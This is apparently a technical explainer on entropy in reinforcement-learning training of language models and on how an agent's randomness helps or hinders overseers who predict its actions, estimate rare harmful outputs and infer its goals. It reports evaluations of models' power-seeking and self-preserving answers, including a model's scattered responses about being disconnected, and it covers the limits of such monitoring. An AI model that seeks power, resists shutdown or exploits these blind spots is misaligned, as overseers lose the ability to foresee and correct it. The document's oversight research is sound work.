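GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. With the usual limit of 20%, training stops raising a rewarded token's probability once it has grown by a fifth. A token at 80% can therefore reach 96%, but one at 1% can reach only 1.2%. A similar limit on decreases keeps training from suppressing unrewarded tokens too quickly. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the limit on decreases raises entropy and the limit on increases reduces it.

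Raising only the upper limit lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more. Rastogi and colleagues found that this worked better than the entropy bonus on both sets of problems, keeping entropy up on mathematics and letting it fall on the mixture. For their larger model, they adjusted the limit by hand between 26% and 28% during training.

Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method ignores the updates from a small random selection of such tokens, while KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the largest contributions. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives their average accuracy on seven mathematics tests:

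| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

These methods can still fail. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of six methods, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy at 3 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, its score on one test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model's answers ran to the length limit, and it almost stopped giving a final answer in the required format. Nearly every answer was therefore wrong, which left the model little to learn from.

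Rounding errors can affect a model's entropy as much as the choice of training method does. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that common training software rounds log probabilities so coarsely that, on average, it overestimates how much a token's probability has risen. Rare tokens then reach the upper limit on that rise too early. With the limits unchanged, fixing the rounding and training with a more precise number format made entropy rise rapidly instead of collapsing. The software may therefore have caused some of the entropy collapses that researchers have reported.

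### Controllers that respond to entropy

Some methods use a controller that measures entropy during training and adjusts the pressure on it. Petrenko and colleagues have two such designs. One adjusts the upper limit, raising it by 5% when entropy is below its starting level and lowering it by 5% when entropy is above that level, while keeping the limit between 20% and 32%. The other, REPO, subtracts a multiple of log probability from the advantage, which has the same effect as an entropy bonus. It doubles the multiple when entropy is too low, halves it when entropy is too high, and can reverse its sign. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a similar method that adjusts the weight of an ordinary entropy bonus to keep entropy above a threshold.

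Petrenko and colleagues tested their controllers on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy during training. Both controllers kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they modified. Models trained with GRPO on one of the two tasks then learned the other poorly, while models trained with REPO kept their ability to explore. Variety that seems to contribute little to the current task can therefore help with the next one, as variety helps a lineage when conditions change.

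However, the paper's best AppWorld result came from a run without a controller. That run used the more precise number format and a simpler method that updates the model only once on each batch of fresh answers. It completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. Repeated updates on the same answers make entropy fall faster, so avoiding them removes part of the problem that the controllers address.

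Luo and colleagues found that a very small intervention can be enough to maintain entropy. Their method, STARE, gives 1.1 times the usual weight to the 10% of tokens in successful answers to which the model assigned the lowest probability, but only while average entropy is below 0.3 nats. Without that condition, a weight of 1.01 slowed the fall in entropy, 1.05 made entropy grow steadily and 2 made it diverge. With the condition, any weight from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near the target.

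When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO for 5,000 steps, its entropy approached zero by about step 1,000, and its accuracy on two competition exams stopped improving. With STARE, accuracy kept rising and ended at 44.2% and 23.8%, compared with 37.1% and 17.7% with GRPO. Many of the tokens to which STARE gave extra weight were words such as "but" and "instead", which often mark a change of approach.

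### Useful variety and noise

High entropy can mean that a model knows several ways to solve a problem, or that it makes many different mistakes. Yu and colleagues separate the two by splitting the entropy of whole answers into three parts:

H = H(right or wrong) + P(right) × H(right answers) + P(wrong) × H(wrong answers).

In the example with three answers, the first part is 0.611 nats, the second is 0.287 and the third is zero, because there is only one wrong answer. Learning to avoid the error removes the first part harmlessly. The harm comes when the odds between the two right answers grow from 6:1 to 33:1, which lowers their entropy from 0.410 to 0.133 nats. This entropy reflects both different methods of solution and different wordings of the same method, so Yu and colleagues also group correct answers by method.

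In Yu and colleagues' comparison, all 12 trained models had higher token entropy in failed attempts than in successful ones. Wherever there was enough data to tell, the models also used a narrower range of correct methods than before training. Measuring token entropy alone would not have revealed this narrowing, because much of the entropy came from wrong answers.

Variety among methods matters most when a model gets several attempts and only one has to succeed. Suppose one method solves 80% of questions, another solves the remaining 20%, and the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of question. If it always uses the first method, it solves 80% of questions however often it tries. If it uses the first method on 80% of attempts and the second on 20%, it is right only 68% of the time on the first attempt but solves 99.4% of questions within 16. This has the same structure as the shared gamble,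 with attempts in place of offspring. Training that rewards each answer separately favours the first method. The 2025 paper on clipping reports the same pattern in experiments, where higher entropy was associated with more questions solved within 32 attempts but not with higher average accuracy.

More entropy does not always mean more useful variety, however. In September 2026, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. The agents first learned from recorded demonstrations. Some learned to predict only the commands, and others also learned to predict what the terminal would print in response. All of them then went through reinforcement learning, in some cases with further practice at predicting the output. The table gives the results for the larger of two models, with 8 billion parameters, on 89 tasks:

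| Demonstrations | Output prediction during reinforcement learning | Entropy of final model (nats) | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | No | 0.716 | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Commands and output | No | 0.779 | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Commands only | Yes | 0.794 | 9.6% | 25.8% |
| Commands and output | Yes | 0.804 | 11.4% | 24.7% |

The agent with the highest entropy ranked third over 16 attempts. The best agent varied its commands more than the agent in the first row did, mostly in the later parts, where it chose settings and file names.

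Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agent in the first row could catch up by acting more randomly. They raised its sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.64, which gave it the same entropy as the best agent. It solved no additional tasks, and none of its scores moved by more than 0.7 percentage points. The original gap of 3.4 points is slightly less than twice its standard error, so the ranking of the agents is uncertain. But the experiment provides no evidence that added randomness can replace learned variety.

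### What a KL penalty preserves

The KL-penalized softmax multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/α), so two answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds at any penalty strength. In the example, the odds between the correct answers would stay at 6 to 1.

That protects variety only if the reference model has it. Suppose the reference model uses one correct method 10,000 times as often as another. If both methods earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the same odds, so even a perfectly trained model almost always uses the first method. Ratios this large arise easily in long texts. If each token of one answer is 1% less likely than the corresponding token of another, the whole answer is about 23,000 times less likely after 1,000 tokens.

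When the penalty is weak, unequal rewards can collapse the optimum onto either method. At α = 0.01, the rarer method needs an extra reward of 0.01 × ln 10,000, or 0.092, to become as common as the other. With an extra 0.05, it is still 67 times rarer, and with an extra 0.15, it is about 330 times more common. Both methods remain in regular use only if the difference in reward falls in a narrow range around 0.092. A designer who wants both would have to give a higher reward to correct answers that the reference rarely gives. Petrenko and colleagues cite a similar method, which adds a reward that depends on how an answer's probability ranks within its batch.

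Many developers have dropped the penalty. Rastogi and colleagues found that it mainly hindered training, because a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point, and that running a second copy of the model to compute it was not worth the computation. Cui and colleagues and Luo and colleagues also set it to zero by default.

### Training entropy and sampling temperature

An entropy figure is hard to interpret without knowing when it was measured and on what texts. Training entropy is measured on the model's fresh answers to training questions and shows how widely the model is exploring at that point. The final model's entropy is measured on its answers after training, often to different questions. Models that write different texts also face different choices, so Zhang and colleagues had every agent score the same texts as well. The agent in the third row of the table had the highest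 entropy on those texts.

These figures can move separately. Petrenko and colleagues found that low entropy throughout training went with lower accuracy, while a difference in entropy in only the last few steps hardly affected accuracy. Reinforcement learning can also raise entropy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the entropy of the agent that had learned only from commands rose from 0.683 to 0.716 nats during reinforcement learning, although that training lasted only 135 steps.

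Whoever runs a model can change its sampling temperature without retraining it. At temperature T, the probability of each token is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, however high the model's entropy was in training. The temperature α in an entropy bonus, by contrast, affects what the model learns. If training reached the exact softmax for α, sampling at T would produce the softmax for αT. Rastogi and colleagues sampled at 1.0 when training their smaller model, because lower temperatures gave too little diversity and higher ones gave incoherent text, but they used 0.7 for testing.

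Raising the sampling temperature after training can restore variety among correct answers, but it also makes errors more likely. In the model whose two correct answers have reached odds of 33 to 1, with errors down to 1%, a temperature of 1.95 would bring the odds back to 6 to 1 but raise the error rate to 7.6%. This calculation treats each whole answer as a single choice.

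## Predicting an agent that chooses at random

Lowering a language model's sampling temperature makes its next word easier to predict. But an overseer may also want to predict how often an agent will do something, what it is trying to achieve, or how it will behave when its situation changes, and randomness affects each of these forecasts differently. If an agent goes left about 88% of the time, an overseer who always predicts left will be wrong about one time in eight. Yet over 10,000 choices, the overseer can expect the agent to go right about 1,192 times, with a standard deviation of only 32, and how often it goes right shows how strongly it prefers left.

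### The next step

For an agent that acts repeatedly, the natural measure of unpredictability is the entropy rate, the average new uncertainty per step for an observer who knows the agent's past. With Xₜ for the agent's state at step t, it is the limit of

H(X₀, X₁, …, X_T) / T

as T grows. Suppose a robot picks one of two corridors by flipping a coin, takes nine steps straight ahead, and then faces the same choice again. It produces 0.693 nats of uncertainty every ten steps, so its entropy rate is 0.069. If it flipped a coin at every step, the rate would be ten times as high.

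In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) train agents to maximize reward minus k times the entropy rate, a method they call predictability-aware reinforcement learning (PARL). The entropy rate measures uncertainty about states rather than actions, so choosing at random between two motor commands with the same effect adds nothing to it. Walking on ice may add a lot, even if the agent always chooses to do it.

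The entropy rate is awkward to use as a penalty because it depends on all the agent's choice probabilities at once. PARL therefore penalizes only the uncertainty that remains about the next state once the action is known. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy that minimizes this penalty also minimizes the entropy rate. However, the penalty does not directly discourage random actions, so an agent that chooses at random incurs no penalty if the outcome of every action is certain.

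The penalty does discourage agents from entering situations with uncertain outcomes. In one task, a robot on a slippery part of the floor had a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction, and robots trained with PARL consistently walked around that part. In another, they flipped a switch that stopped the moving obstacles, although this slightly lowered their reward.

The next table compares the learning method PPO with and without the penalty. The strong penalty has k = 0.5, and the weak one has k = 0.1 for driving and 0.05 for the simulated robots. Entropy rates can be negative here because the states are continuous.

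| Task | Reward: no penalty | Weak | Strong | Entropy rate: no penalty | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 18.9 | 21.1 | 21.0 | −0.88 | −1.43 | −1.51 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,145 | 3,414 | 1,212 | 0.74 | −0.16 | −1.98 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 3,014 | 3,185 | 1,218 | 0.52 | 0.27 | −6.44 |
| "Half-cheetah" | 5,192 | 5,115 | 4,462 | 0.82 | 0.27 | −0.97 |

These rates are averages of the logarithm of a prediction model's squared error. On the highway, the strong penalty therefore nearly halved the typical squared error. The weak penalty lowered the entropy rate in all four tasks with little or no loss of reward, though rewards varied a lot between runs. The strong penalty reduced the walker's and the ant's rewards by about 60%.

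The highway drivers became more predictable by slowing down and no longer overtaking. They earned less per step (0.71 instead of 0.77) but more in total, because their episodes lasted longer. Predictable driving isn't always cautious, though. In a roundabout, the main source of uncertainty, the drivers kept a constant high speed to get through quickly.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also added the penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC) and kept its entropy bonus. The entropy rate was −0.70 for the ant and −0.02 for the half-cheetah. With DDPG, a method whose trained policy has no randomness, the rates were 4.14 and 3.84. So an agent that never randomizes can still move in ways that are hard for a model to predict. But the prediction model received the agent's latest action as input, so these figures leave out most of the uncertainty that an entropy bonus adds. The comparison also lacks plain SAC,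 so it can't isolate the effect of the bonus.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) compares four methods on a walking task, and plain SAC produced the most erratic gaits. The paper's own method adds to SAC a penalty on uncertainty about the whole sequence of actions, given the sequence of states. It produced regular, repetitive gaits and scored higher than SAC on all six tasks. Because this method keeps SAC's entropy bonus, the experiment shows the effect of adding the penalty, not the effect of removing the bonus. Its prediction model also uses the state that follows each action, which is not available to an overseer making a forecast.

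None of these experiments tested whether an entropy bonus makes overseers' forecasts better or worse. A direct test would train the same robots with and without the bonus, select pairs that earn similar rewards, and have people or prediction programs forecast each robot's actions.

### Agents that pay for what they observe

A robot also becomes easier to predict if training penalizes it for using information. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) train a robot that condenses each observation into a summary and predicts the next summary. Training penalizes the robot only for the information it failed to predict. On average, this penalty is proportional to the KL divergence of the new summary's distribution from the predicted one, so it works like a KL penalty with the robot's own prediction as the reference.

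The robot can reduce the penalty by predicting better or by avoiding situations that are hard to predict. In a driving simulation, cars trained this way overtook less often and stayed farther behind the car in front, because overtaking and tailgating require precise information about other cars. On a walking task with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation (about 0.2 nats), the method achieved a reward of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for the best alternative with the same budget. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies with so little information often get less reward than unrestricted ones.

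They also prove a limit on how much such a robot loses if it stops observing and acts only on its predictions. If it uses C nats of information per episode and the highest possible return is R, it loses at most

R √(C/2).

The limit is 10% of the highest return, R, at C = 0.02, and it reaches R at C = 2, where it guarantees nothing. The walker's budget adds up to about 21 nats over 100 steps, far beyond the range in which the guarantee is useful. In experiments, however, robots trained this way did better than those trained with the alternatives when many of their observations were missing.

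An overseer often can't see everything that an agent sees, which adds I(S;A), the mutual information between the agent's situation and its action, to the overseer's uncertainty. Penalizing the agent for using information about its situation reduces this term. If the agent ignores its situation, the term is zero, and an overseer who can't see the situation predicts the agent as well as one who can. Such an agent has no reason to randomize unless something like an entropy bonus rewards it for doing so.

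Suppose left is worth 1 and right 0 in three situations out of four, and the reverse in the fourth. The table gives an overseer's uncertainty about each choice, in nats:

| Agent | α | Overseer sees the situation | Overseer doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for information | 0.5 | 0.262 | 0.459 |
| Pays for information | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets an entropy bonus | 0.5 | 0.365 | 0.619 |
| Gets an entropy bonus | 1 | 0.582 | 0.666 |

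At α = 1, the agent that is penalized for using information always goes left without checking its situation, so it makes the wrong choice whenever going right is better.

### How often, and how rarely

Rare behaviour is harder to measure than everyday choices. If an agent does something with probability p in each independent run, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an overseer needs

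n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p

runs. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs. Conversely, if an overseer sees no cases in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.3%. In a deployment with a million runs a day, that would still allow about 3,000 cases a day.

One run is enough to show what a deterministic agent does in a given situation. A random agent needs many more runs, but they can reveal a weak tendency that a single run would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight language models. One of them, with 8 billion parameters, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least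 one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The estimates apply only to the temperature used, since lowering it makes rare answers rarer.

Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful answer has a probability of 10% in the altered model and 0.01% in the original, it counts as a thousandth of a case. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

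Users also write requests that no evaluator has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate how dangerous the worst request in a much larger deployment will be. For each test request, they measure the probability that the model responds with a particular unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities. Under their statistical model, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

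For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a fifth with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of about one in 170. An evaluator can make this forecast before seeing any case of the behaviour, because the model gives small but measurable probabilities to answers it almost never produces.

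When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of the worst request for specific harmful outputs, their method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model seem safer than it is.

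They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions from developers. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no instruction in the small test had made the unwanted answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. All these tests rely on the assumption that later requests resemble the earlier ones, but people trying to misuse a model can change their approach when it refuses.

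### Consistent and scattered errors

If an agent does something wrong, an overseer will want to know whether it would do the same thing again. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into bias, the error in its average behaviour, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

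They tested language models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it answered the same question about being disconnected. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged.

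Harder questions also take longer to answer, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the questions themselves may cause this scatter. A short argument may make only one or two answers plausible, while longer arguments can support more, whichever model is reasoning.

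Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that a share of the error is a poor guide to danger, and that most of the experiments don't show larger models becoming less consistent. The research team agreed in a reply that "coherence" was a confusing term and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

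An example with two possible answers supports RobertM's point about danger. If an agent gives the wrong answer with probability e, its squared bias is 2e² and its variance is 2e(1 − e), so its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 1 − e. An agent that is wrong 12% of the time has an error-incoherence of 88%. One that causes a disaster once in a million runs has an error-incoherence of 99.9999%, whether the disaster is a slip or a careful plan. An overseer can therefore use error-incoherence to judge whether another attempt is likely to go differently, but not to work out what the agent was aiming at when it failed.

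### Inferring what an agent wants

Random choices can reveal an agent's aims. Under the softmax rule, the denominator cancels from the odds between two actions, which leaves

Q(a) − Q(b) = α ln[p(a)/p(b)].

Suppose an overseer watches 100 choices and sees the agent go left 88 times. The logarithm of 88/12 is 1.99, with a standard error of 0.31. If α is 0.5, left is worth about 1.00 more than right, give or take 0.15. A deterministic agent goes left all 100 times whether left is better by 0.01 or by 100. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise points out that a deterministic expert reveals which action has the highest expected value, but not how much better it is than the others.

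Both too much and too little noise make an agent's aims hard to infer from its choices. To measure a difference in value of 1 between two actions with a standard error of 0.1, an overseer needs about 240 choices at α = 0.5. The overseer needs about 22,000 at α = 0.1, because the agent almost never takes the worse action, and about 10,000 at α = 5, because the agent takes both actions almost equally often.

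Random choice is most useful to an overseer who can only watch the agent. An overseer who can change the payoffs doesn't need the noise, because they can add a known reward to the right-hand option and halve the range of possible preferences after each choice. In ten trials, this narrows a deterministic agent's preference from between 0 and 2 to within 0.002.

The overseer also has to know where the noise comes from. The overseer can infer only the ratio of value differences to α from choice frequencies, so an agent with weak preferences and a low temperature looks the same as one with strong preferences and a high temperature. With a KL penalty, the overseer must first divide the agent's odds by those of the reference policy. In the earlier example, the reference policy went left 10% of the time and the agent went left 45% of the time, although left was worth 1 more than right. An overseer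 who ignored the reference policy would conclude that the agent slightly preferred right.

Even exact values may not reveal what an agent is rewarded for. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer rewards from behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that the rewards can then help forecast behaviour, possibly in a different environment, and that entropy regularization makes the problem better posed. It doesn't make the answer unique, however. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

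r(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

An overseer who knows every choice probability π(a|s) can still pick any value function V and get a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

Suppose a robot at α = 0.5 goes through the left of two doors 88% of the time. It may earn 1 for using that door, or 1.01 one step later for something in the room behind it, which has the same value at a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot has nothing to choose inside the room, no amount of watching can distinguish the two explanations. Watching it again after moving the contents of the left room to the right one would distinguish them, because a robot rewarded for the door would still go left 88% of the time, while one rewarded for the contents would go left only 12% of the time.

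### When the situation changes

Many changes are smaller than swapping two rooms. Suppose a change in the situation, or an error in the overseer's estimates, shifts the value of every action by at most ε. Under the softmax rule,

ln p(a) = Q(a)/α − ln Σ exp(Q(b)/α).

The first term changes by at most ε/α. Every exponential in the sum changes by a factor of at most exp(ε/α), so the logarithm of the sum also changes by at most ε/α. The log probability of any action therefore changes by at most 2ε/α.

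At α = 0.5, an error of 0.05 can raise the probability of any action by at most 22%. If the agent takes an action once in a thousand times, the error can raise that to at most 1.22 times in a thousand. An agent that always takes the best action has no such limit, since a tiny error can make it switch completely between two actions of nearly equal value.

However, if the best action leads by more than 2ε, a maximizer doesn't change its behaviour, while a softmax agent may still shift slightly. An overseer who knows the size of that lead can predict the maximizer with certainty. But the overseer can't learn the size of the lead by watching the maximizer repeat the same choice, so a small change can end a long, perfectly regular record without warning.

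The softmax agent's smoother response lowers its reward. α must be at least 0.29 to ensure that an error of 0.1 never more than doubles an action's probability. At α = 0.29, if one of ten actions is worth 0.6 more than the other nine, the agent takes it only 47% of the time and loses an average of 0.32 in reward per choice.

The limit also weakens when small changes add up. If every step's reward changes by 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, the value of an action can change by as much as 1. At α = 0.5, its probability can then rise as much as 55-fold. Small shifts in the log probability of each token likewise add up over a long text.
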